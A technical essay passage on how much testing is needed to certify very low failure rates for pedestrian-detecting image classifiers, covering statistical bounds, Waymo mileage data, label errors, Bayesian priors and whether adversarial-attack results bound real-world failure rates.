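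A program that just meets this requirement fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. A 95% bound from a failure-free test would take three times as long as these average waits.

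Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time, but they point out that a test has to determine whether each answer is correct. For an image classifier, 1,000 processors that each handle 10,000 images a second would finish the 3.2 × 10¹³ images in 37 days, but a person who checked one image every second, without sleeping, would need about a million years to check the answers.

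Another approach is to fix errors and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate once 23 bugs were removed. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

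Redundancy may make a system safer, but a tester would still have to run the whole system for as long as before to show that simultaneous failures are rare enough. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system goes with the majority. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. A manufacturer that combines several neural networks, hoping they will not all miss the same pedestrian, would also have to test the combined system for just as long.

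Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the evaluator knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours before it fails. An evaluator who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must therefore first observe it doing so for that long.

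According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard describes it as a very difficult way to show ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars, using miles instead of inputs or hours. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

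Many more miles are needed if the cars are sometimes in fatal crashes, as Kalra and Paddock expect. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That would reduce the rule of three to 0.69/*p*, making the test about three quarters smaller. A target ten times stricter requires a test ten times as large.

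Between 2009 and 2015, Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports. The company calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 actual injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, by which they expected a few million miles to be informative about injuries.

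Clubic notes, however, that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. That human rate also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's figures come only from city streets. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo adds 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace the fleet would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 43 years and 11 billion in about 54. Waymo also collected much of this mileage while carrying paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what testing could show before the cars went on sale.

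Even that much driving would produce too few images for the strictest target in the pedestrian example. Driving 271 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes about 11 million hours, and one camera would record about 1.2 trillion images in that time. The test requires about 27 times as many.

### Labels, film and new places

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ holds only if the evaluator can recognise an error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figure was at least 6%. People reviewed only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, so the count excludes wrong labels that the algorithm missed.

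With 3.3% of labels wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to make 330 errors in 10,000 images. The evaluator can remove these false errors by re-examining every image on which the classifier and the label disagree. But if a pedestrian is missing from the label and the classifier also misses them, this check won't find the error. The failure rate can therefore be as high as the rate of disagreement plus the share of wrong labels. To certify a target of 10⁻⁷, an evaluator would need labels with fewer than one mistake in 10 million, or some other way to know what was in front of the camera, such as a test track where staff placed the dummy themselves.

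The formula also assumes that the images are independent. At 70 km/h, a car moves only 65 centimetres between two images, so an hour of film contains far fewer than 108,000 independent tests. Suppose that after missing a person, the classifier misses them again in the next image with probability *r* = 95%. Misses then come in runs of 20 images on average, and new runs begin at a rate of about *p*(1 − *r*) per image. An error-free test must be long enough that a run would very likely have begun if the failure rate were *p*. This takes about 3 ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*)) images, 20 times as many as the table gives.

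Correlation between images also weakens evidence that a classifier misses its target. The 4 errors in 10,000 images might all show the same cyclist in the same clip. If the 10,000 images come from 100 separate clips, the evaluator has in effect observed one failure in 100 clips, and the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4% of clips. Counting clips, encounters or whole drives instead of images avoids most of the problem, as long as different clips don't show the same street on the same afternoon.

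A change in the images can matter more than the size of the sample. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. For a classifier that is right 75% of the time, the sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 test images is about 0.4 points, roughly a thirtieth of the ImageNet drop.

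A car meets larger changes than that, such as snow, new cities or a different camera. If a share *s* of the images in use belongs to a kind that never appears in the test, the failure rate can be up to *s* higher than the test suggests. A target of 10⁻⁷ allows at most one such image in 10 million. Driving data show a similar problem on a coarser scale. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American car insurers' research body, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, their crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', Clubic reports. That may be chance in a smaller sample, but an evaluator couldn't assume that the average holds in each city.

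### Using the test again

An evaluator who has gathered 30 million labelled images will want to use them more than once. Suppose the developers submit 20 versions of the classifier, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Results on the same images are usually related, which lowers this figure. To keep it at or below 5% however the results are related, the evaluator can allow each version a 0.25% chance of passing. Testing 20 versions this way takes only twice as many images as testing one, 6/*p* instead of 3/*p*.

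This correction works only if the test results don't influence the later versions. If the developers look at the 4 errors in 10,000 images, train the classifier on those images and run the test again, they may well get a perfect score. That score would not justify an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, because the four images are now training data. Recht and colleagues found that reusing test sets did less damage than many researchers had feared. Classifiers that did better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too, so years of competition on the same images don't seem to explain the drop in accuracy. But they measured differences of whole percentage points, so their results cannot rule out an effect that would matter at 10⁻⁷.

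Earlier test results may also no longer apply after a change to the classifier. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. They use data from a command and control system to show how slowly reliability improves. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing had found the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones rarely caused failures. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

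Programmers can try to limit a repair to one part of a program, but further training changes weights that the network uses for every image, so an improvement for pedestrians in low sun may cause new errors in rain. Without an argument that the old results carry over, a manufacturer with a target of 10⁻⁷ and monthly updates has to run the full test every month, on 30 million images that the developers have not learned from. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth's case against test accuracy rests partly on having to repeat the test. Whether old results carry over is also a question for Waymo's 271 million miles, which were driven over several years with many versions of the software.

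### Counting what engineers already know

All these calculations treat the classifier as a black box, but engineers usually know something about it. They may have years of experience with an earlier version, or good reasons to trust the design. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

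Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and it is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. A further *t* hours without a failure change *b* to *b* + *t* and leave *a* as it was. For images, with *a* = 1, the evaluator can be 95% sure of meeting the target once *b* + *n* reaches 3 divided by the target, where *n* is the number of images tested without a failure. The prior therefore replaces *b* test images. Even a prior equivalent to 99% of the 3.2 × 10¹³ images would leave 320 billion to test. In Littlewood and Strigini's own example, an evaluator who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but tests for only a thousand must essentially hold that belief before testing begins.

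Their formula assumes a particular shape for the prior, and a different kind of knowledge can reduce the number of test images further. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim about a failure probability but is not certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the classifier's failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per image, and we assume nothing about the remaining 1%. Before any test, the probability of an error on the next image could be as high as 1%, because the classifier might get every image wrong if the expert is mistaken.

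An error-free test of 10,000 images sharply reduces this bound. A high failure rate would almost certainly have produced an error in the test, and a very low one adds little to the probability of an error on the next image. The worst case is a failure rate *p* of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of test images. The probability of passing the test and then failing on the next image is then *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 0.37/*n*. Multiplying this by the 1% of doubt gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the 10⁻⁷ that the expert allows gives a probability of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for an error on the next image. Without the expert's judgement, the rule of three gives a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 error-free images, although that figure is a 95% bound and not an average probability.

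For the strictest target in the pedestrian example, the same reasoning reduces the test from 32 trillion images to about 40 billion, or from 34,000 years of film to 42. But the expert must already be 99% sure before the test that the failure rate is far below 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The test cannot check that belief, because a classifier with a failure rate of 10⁻¹² would pass the 40-billion-image test 96% of the time.

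Such confidence in a neural network is hard to justify. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. The calculation also requires the new product to be similar to the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. An earlier classifier would count as a success only if someone had established that it met its own extreme target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but the improvement is not dramatic.

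They see more promise in designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If the plant needed more protection than that, separate safety mechanisms had to provide it. About 30,000 independent demands without a failure would certify a limit of 10⁻⁴.

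## When attack results bound the failure rate

Attacking the classifier could bound its failure rate with far fewer images than plain testing needs. The argument for this has three premises. An "ordinary image" here means one without dust, glare or any other disturbance.

1. Coverage: every image that the camera delivers in use is a version of some ordinary image, lies inside that image's perturbation set, and has the same correct label.
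2. Search: if a perturbation set contains a misclassified version, the attack finds one.
3. Sampling: the attacked images show how often this happens among all ordinary images.

If all three premises hold, the failure rate cannot exceed the attack error. The coverage premise alone implies that the failure rate cannot exceed the worst-case error. Replacing the worst-case error with the measured attack error also requires the premises about search and sampling, neither of which holds exactly in practice.

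### What coverage proves

Let *X* be an ordinary image with the correct label *Y*, and let *X′* be the disturbed version that the camera delivers. Coverage means that *X′* lies in the perturbation set *S*(*X*). If the classifier mislabels *X′*, then *S*(*X*) contains at least one misclassified version, namely *X′* itself. Every failure in use therefore belongs to an ordinary image that counts towards the worst-case error:

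P(*f*(*X′*) ≠ *Y*) ≤ P(*f*(*x′*) ≠ *Y* for some *x′* in *S*(*X*))

The left side is the failure rate per image, and the right side is the worst-case error among all ordinary images, of which the test set is only a sample.

The proof assumes nothing about the cause of the disturbance. The inequality holds for the average rate even if glare occurs mostly in scenes where people wear dark coats and successive images are nearly identical. It also holds if nobody ever sees the clean version of a picture taken through a dirty lens. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, express the condition as a coupling, which pairs the images of two distributions. For each label separately, there must be a pairing in which paired images never differ by more than the permitted distance, but the evaluator doesn't have to know that pairing.

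Coverage alone cannot give a bound smaller than the worst-case error, because the camera might deliver a misclassified version of every ordinary image that has one. The failure rate would then equal the worst-case error. More generally, *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the worst-case error is the highest error rate that any covered distribution can produce. A smaller bound requires knowing something about which disturbances occur and how often.

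If the test images come from the operating distribution, including its dust and glare, coverage is automatic because every image lies in its own perturbation set. But attacking these images doesn't help the evaluator, because the test error already estimates the failure rate and is never above the worst-case error. An attack can improve on plain testing only when the test images lack disturbances that occur in use, such as dirt on the lens. The evaluator then doesn't have to photograph pedestrians under every such disturbance.

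### Disturbances outside the set

Some disturbances will fall outside the usual perturbation set, which, as *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, leaves out many valid changes. Let *q* be the probability that an image in use breaks the coverage condition. A failure either happens inside the set, where the theorem applies, or outside it, which has a probability of at most *q*. So

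failure rate ≤ worst-case error + *q*.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for an evaluator who knows only the average size of the disturbances. If the average is μ, at most a fraction μ/*R* of them can be larger than *R*, because a larger fraction would push the average above μ. The failure rate is therefore at most the worst-case error within a perturbation set of radius *R*, plus μ/*R*.

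The average is of no use for strict targets. Suppose the target is one error in 10 million images, and the most strongly altered pixel changes by one brightness step on average. For μ/*R* to fall to 10⁻⁷, the set would have to allow changes of 10 million steps. But a pixel in an ordinary greyscale image has only 256 levels, so a set that allows changes of 255 steps already contains every possible image, including a misclassified version of every test image.

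To show by observation that disturbances fall outside the set less than once in 10 million images, an evaluator needs about 30 million independent observations without an exception, as many as it would need to test the classifier directly. The alternative is a physical argument, for example that a certain component cannot change a pixel by more than two steps. The strength of such arguments depends on the kind of disturbance.

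Enlarging the set reduces *q* but increases the worst-case error. Campi and colleagues demonstrate this trade-off on a toy problem. They scatter 500 random points over a disk of radius 1, draw the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and ask how often a new point will fall outside it if the distribution shifts by 0.001 on average. Their best upper bound across 30 values of *R* is 21%. Under a shift they chose to be very harmful, the actual rate is 12%. The bound is within a factor of two of the actual rate only because they chose a harmful shift.

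A perturbation can also change the correct label. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) uses photographs of house numbers, where the task is to name the digit in the centre. Shifting the picture by a few pixels can put a neighbouring digit there. If the evaluator includes such shifts in the perturbation set but keeps the old label, a classifier that still answers "5" when the central digit is now a 2 looks perfectly robust. That answer is wrong in use, but the worst-case error doesn't include it.

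Sets that are too large can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose that in very dense fog, a road with a pedestrian and an empty road produce the same grey image. If this image belongs to the perturbation sets of both, any label for it counts as an error for one of them. Pydi and Jog point out that even the best possible classifier can therefore have a worst-case error above zero. If the set extends a distance ε from each image, the error can be zero only when images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. For a target of 10⁻⁷, an overlap that affects one ordinary image in a million is enough to make certification impossible. (The upper bound remains valid in this case, but it is too high to help.)

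### Errors that the attack misses

The attack error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so it can be lower than the failure rate even with perfect coverage.

For example, suppose dusk makes 5% of the images in use so dark that the classifier gets them wrong. The perturbation set includes this darkening, so the worst-case error is at least 5%. If the attack tries only random speckle and finds errors on 1% of the images, the attack error is not an upper bound on the failure rate, which is five times higher.

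An evaluator could lower the error rate an attack finds by stopping the attack sooner, so that rate should not be called an upper bound on the worst-case error. It can be far below the worst case. Uesato and colleagues attacked a defended ImageNet classifier that had kept 75% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation, and their stronger search reduced this to 0%. The original attack had found a 25% error rate when the worst-case error on the same perturbation set was 100%. A stronger attack gives a closer estimate, but only a proof that an image has no misclassified version can rule out failures the attack missed.

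### One hundred attacked images

Suppose the attack finds an error whenever one exists. The evaluator draws 100 ordinary images at random, attacks each one, and finds no errors. The result looks impressive because the attack has in effect searched an enormous number of altered images.

Statistically, however, the evaluator has 100 observations, because each ordinary image either has a misclassified version or doesn't. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the worst-case error is about 3%, the same as for 100 unaltered images classified without an error. In the car, a failure rate of 3% would mean about 3,200 wrong labels an hour.

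Searching more thoroughly around the same 100 images doesn't lower this upper bound. Making those images slightly brighter or darker doesn't produce a pedestrian in an unusual coat who appears in none of them. Uesato and colleagues make the related point that the worst-case error certifies a model only at a fixed set of points. To lower the bound to 10⁻⁷, the evaluator would have to attack 30 million ordinary images without any attack succeeding. At one second per attack, this would take 347 days on one processor.

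The classifier is also less likely to pass under a perfect attack than in a plain test, because it has to label every version of each image correctly instead of just one. A classifier that fails once in a billion images in use can have a worst-case error of 30%, in which case it would almost certainly fail within the first few dozen attacks.

Campi and colleagues bound the worst-case error without separate test images, using only the data used to fit the model. They count the data points that either influence the solution or have an altered version that the model gets wrong. Their proofs require a convex fitting problem, one without misleading local optima, which excludes the usual training of neural networks. The number of data points still limits how tight the bound can be. In an application with 1,350 measurements, their lowest upper bound was 2.93%, although at a much stricter confidence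 level of 99.99%.

A sample of 100 images can show that the worst-case error is too high for the bounding argument to work for this classifier and perturbation set, but not that it is low enough. If one of 100 attacks succeeds, the 95% lower bound on the worst-case error is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times a target of 10⁻⁷.

The numbers are less discouraging for a target per encounter. The brake was allowed to miss a pedestrian in all of the last ten images in one encounter out of 100. Each test input is therefore a sequence of ten images, and the perturbation set contains altered sequences. If a perfect attack found no failures in 299 sequences, this would bound the worst-case error at 1%. Filming the sequences on a test track in good weather would avoid waiting 300,000 hours for them on the road, but only if the perturbation set covered every difference between the track and the road,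 including the variety of people and clothes. Small changes in brightness cover very few of these differences.

### How loose the bound can be

Suppose all three premises hold and the worst-case error is 100%. The failure rate can still be tiny, as a very simple classifier shows.

The classifier is linear, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues describe, and gives each of an image's 100 pixels a weight of 1. Its score is the weighted sum minus the threshold, so a score above zero means "pedestrian". One pedestrian image has a score of 5, and the perturbation set allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1. An attacker darkens every pixel by 0.1, which lowers the score by 10, to −5. If every image has a score of 5, this attack always works, so the worst-case error is 100%.

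Now let each pixel become brighter or darker by 0.1 at random, with equal probability. The score falls to zero or below only if at least 75 of the 100 pixels become darker, since 75 × 0.1 − 25 × 0.1 = 5. The probability of this is the same as that of at least 75 heads in 100 tosses of a coin:

Σ (from *k* = 75 to 100) of C(100, *k*) ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

The classifier fails about 2.8 times in 10 million images, and the bound of 100% is some 3.5 million times too high.

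The gap grows rapidly with the number of pixels. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image at a distance ε from a flat boundary between two labels. If a random change is equally likely to be any change of size up to δ, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2),

where *n* is the number of pixel values. They measure both distances as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. In the example, ε is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the formula also gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, although it describes a slightly different kind of noise. With 10,000 pixels and the same ratio of ε to δ, the result is about 10⁻⁶²⁵.

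Neural networks behave similarly, if less extremely. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and looked for the smallest attack that worked on each test image. For the median pair, they found one for 90% of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. When the random changes were up to twice as large as the attack, only 0.17% of the images were misclassified even once. That share rose to 2.6% for changes up to five times as large and 41% for changes up to ten times as large. For a standard ImageNet network, whose inputs have far more pixel values, the attack worked on 94% of the images, and random changes up to ten times its size caused an error on 2.5% of those.

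It would be a mistake to conclude that real disturbances are almost harmless. Galloway and colleagues exposed networks to white noise, rotations, deformations and several attacks, and the networks tolerated white noise best. In white noise, each pixel changes independently, whereas a speck of dust or a raindrop affects many neighbouring pixels in the same way. In the 100-pixel example, suppose that pixels change in blocks, and that each block becomes brighter or darker by 0.1 at random:

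| Pixels that change together | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 50% |

No pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any row, so the worst-case error is 100% in every row. Dusk raises the failure rate further because it only darkens the image. If it lowers every pixel by 0.1, this classifier fails every time, as it does under attack. Uniform darkening would not affect a classifier with as many negative weights as positive ones, but some other pattern of light and shade would make it fail.

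Images close to the boundary also narrow the gap. If the score is 0.5 instead of 5, independent random changes cause an error 31% of the time. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a score of 0.5, perhaps because it shows a distant pedestrian in poor light, and the rest have a score of 5. The failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than for the typical image. Sutton and colleagues prove that attacks lose their advantage over random noise if typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary as the number of pixels grows.

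Campi and colleagues compare worst-case error with the failure rate under real disturbances, although their data are not images. NASA flew a remote-controlled, scaled-down airliner into repeated stalls. From 12 of the flights, the researchers fitted a model that predicts a range for the lift from two angles describing the aircraft's position in the airflow. The model fails when the measured lift is outside the range. Their perturbation set was a region that typically contains the differences between flights. On four new flights, the model failed on 1.9% of the measurements, while their bounds placed the worst-case error between 4.8% and 12%, about 2.5 to 6 times the failure rate. But each measurement consists of only three numbers, so a disturbance is much more likely to be in a harmful direction than a disturbance of 360,960 pixels.

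An evaluator cannot correct for the looseness of the bound by dividing the worst-case error by a standard factor, because the right factor ranges from 1 to several million in these examples. Narrowing the range requires information about how often each disturbance occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* divides the space of images into small cells, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and weights the cells by how often their images occur in use. This gives an estimate with a confidence level instead of a worst case.

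### Reading an attack result

The gaps add up in a single inequality. Let *a* be the share of all ordinary images on which the attack would find an error, *m* the share on which an error exists but the attack would miss it, and *q* the probability that an image in use breaks the coverage condition. The worst-case error is *a* + *m*, so

failure rate ≤ *a* + *m* + *q*.

To certify a target of 10⁻⁷, the evaluator must show that *a* + *m* + *q* is below 10⁻⁷. The sample of attacked images gives an upper confidence bound only for *a*. If half of the target is allotted to *a*, the test requires 60 million images with no successful attack, and *m* + *q* must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A stronger attack moves errors from *m* to *a* without changing their sum.

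Errors on unaltered images are an exception because they are evidence about the failure rate itself, provided the images represent the operating distribution. Ordinary testing finds these errors without an attack, so the evaluator should report them separately. In the table, "above" and "below" mean that the whole confidence interval for the attack error is above or below the target. With 100 images and a target of 10⁻⁷, one successful attack puts the interval above the target, but the interval cannot fall below it even if every attack on those images fails.

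| Attack error | What follows about the worst-case error | What follows about the failure rate | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the target | It is above the target | Nothing, and this perturbation set cannot certify the target | That the classifier misses the target in use |
| Below the target, but the attack may miss errors | Only that it is at least as high as the attack error | Nothing | That the classifier meets the target, or is safer than one with a higher attack error |
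| Below the target, and *a* + *m* is too, but coverage is unknown | It is below the target | Nothing about disturbances outside the set | That the classifier meets the target in use |
| Below the target, and *a* + *m* + *q* is too | It is below the target | It is below the target, so the target is certified | How far below the target it is |

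## Choosing image changes that match what a camera meets

An attack result is evidence about the failure rate only if the perturbation set covers the disturbances the camera will meet. Most published attacks use sets that are easy to define and compare, but these omit many changes that any camera produces. An evaluator therefore has to build the set from the disturbances the camera will meet and exclude changes that alter the correct label.

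### Limits on pixel changes

Researchers usually limit the size of an image change using one of three measures. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any pixel, ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change. The table gives all three for each of four changes to a greyscale image from the car's camera, with brightness in steps from 0 to 255. A person would still see the pedestrian after any of these changes.

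| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image becomes 4 steps brighter | 4 | 2,403 | 360,960 |
| A speck of dust darkens 20 × 20 pixels by 100 steps | 100 | 2,000 | 400 |
| A dead pixel shows 0 instead of 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| A figure 100 pixels tall, 150 steps darker than a plain background, moves one pixel sideways | 150 | 2,121 | 200 |

An ℓ∞ limit suits rounding errors and faint sensor noise, which change every pixel a little. If the limit is small, nobody can see the change, so the correct label stays the same. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ limit of 4 steps out of 255, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Only the first change in the table fits within that limit. An ℓ0 limit suits dead pixels because it allows a few pixels to change by any amount. An ℓ2 limit allows many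 small changes or a few large ones. It is mathematically convenient but hard to tie to a particular fault.

Raising the ℓ∞ limit enough to allow the dead pixel doesn't work. The limit would have to be 200 steps, but 128 steps is already enough to turn every pixel in any photograph the same mid-grey. Every photograph's perturbation set then contains the same blank grey image, whether or not the photograph shows a pedestrian.

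Some published sets of allowed changes are also smaller than they look. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used ℓ2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and raising each by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 1.5, three times the larger limit.

### Rotations, weather, rendered scenes and patches

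A knocked camera mount turns and shifts the whole image. Two or three numbers describe such a change, so an evaluator can try every combination on a grid. Suppose the mount can turn the image by up to 3° either way and shift it by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Turning a 752 × 480 image in steps of an eighth of a degree moves its corners by about 1 pixel per step, while half-degree steps would move them by almost 4. With eighth-degree turns and one-pixel shifts, the grid has 49 angles × 81 shifts = 3,969 versions of each image. A computer that labels 10,000 images a second would check 1,000 images in under seven minutes.

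This search finds every error on the grid but doesn't check the angles between grid points. The range of angles also needs a limit. Galloway and colleagues rotated images of house numbers by at most 30°, because beyond that many informative pixels left the frame and the digits were far from their natural orientation.

A modest change in the range can decide the outcome. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a verification program had up to 20 minutes to prove that a classifier was safe under shear, which slants the image. It succeeded on 76 of 100 images when the limit on the shear parameter was 0.1, and on only 4 when the limit was 0.2. (Some of the other 96 may be safe as well, since a failed proof is not an error.)

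There are standard ways to simulate blur, noise and weather. Taori and colleagues used 38 of them, including motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. A simple formula for fog changes each pixel *x* to (1 − *t*)*x* + *tA*, where *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* its density. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60, the hedge behind it 90, and the fog 200. At *t* = 0.5 the coat becomes 130 and the hedge 145. The pedestrian is still visible, although the coat has changed by 70 steps, far more than the leaderboard allows. At *t* = 0.99 both round to 199 and the pedestrian has vanished. The useful limit for *t* lies between these values, and people have to find it by looking at the images.

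Noise is harder to treat this way because its pattern differs in every image, even though its strength is a single number. If the attack can choose the worst pattern, it is an ordinary pixel attack. If the evaluator draws patterns at random, the result is an estimate rather than a worst case.

None of these operations can turn a photograph of a man in a raincoat into one of a child in a carnival costume. A graphics program can, because it draws the scene from a description of the people, the road and the sun. The correct label is also certain, since the program placed the pedestrian. But the classifier may recognise drawn fabric more easily than real fabric, so the evaluator needs evidence that the drawings match what the camera would record. Filming some of the same scenes on a test track is one way to get it.

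A patch is a region of limited size in which the attacker may put any pattern, including one that looks like a wet leaf or a splash of mud. Valentin cites attacks with altered objects that worked from different viewpoints and distances, and other researchers who doubt that such attacks would matter to a moving car. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, placed a single patch on every image, covering 3% to 100% of it. At 100%, none of the original image remains, so it is no longer a mistake for the classifier to change its answer.

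### Random noise and directed changes

The argument for attacking a system that has no opponent depends largely on how often random changes cause the errors that attacks find. Sutton and colleagues compared attacks with random noise on CIFAR-10, two other collections of small images, and two ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. For each image, they drew 2,000 random changes uniformly from all changes up to a chosen multiple of the ℓ2 size of the smallest successful attack. Because images have so many pixel values, nearly all of these changes are close to the maximum size.

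| Test images | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, up to 2 times the attack's size | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
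| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures for the small images are medians over the pairs of classes, and the last three columns include only images on which the attack had worked. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, which gave little protection against attacks and reduced accuracy a lot.

These results rule out random noise as a substitute for an attack, but noise can still cause more errors than a safety target allows. If 0.17% of the images fail at least once in 2,000 tries, at least 0.0017 ÷ 2,000 = 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ of all the tries were errors. That is more than eight times a target of 10⁻⁷, from noise only twice as large as the attack. For ResNet50 and noise ten times as large, the same calculation gives at least 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Even an image that survived all 2,000 tries could still have an error rate of 0.15% under that noise, by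 the rule of three.

The experiment cannot show how often dust and glare cause errors, because they change neighbouring pixels together.

### Whether an accident can act like an attack

Meyers and colleagues state as an assumption that small disturbances are inevitable in cameras and that attacks simulate the failures these disturbances cause. They list calculation errors, lens flare, lens aberration, dust, sensor failure, low light and precipitation, which all create noise that "could inadvertently become adversarial". They would treat a failing sensor as an adversary even if every user is honest.

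Valentin takes the opposite view in a certification framework, which is a master's thesis rather than an official standard. Training assumes that images in use come independently from the same distribution as the training images, and an attacker violates this assumption by constructing images on purpose. Valentin concludes that if ordinary images satisfy it, adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur, or will not occur at all, so a classifier needs a defense against them only when there is an adversary.

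Sutton and colleagues' results support Valentin on one point, since an undirected change will hardly ever reproduce the pattern that an attack finds. But "minimal likelihood" is not a number, and a target of one error in 10 million leaves room for very little. The premise is also doubtful for a car. If the training photographs came from clean lenses, the first speck of dust violates the assumption without any adversary, and the same speck then sits in every image until somebody wipes the lens. (Valentin deals with unfamiliar images separately, through checks that run while the system is in use.)

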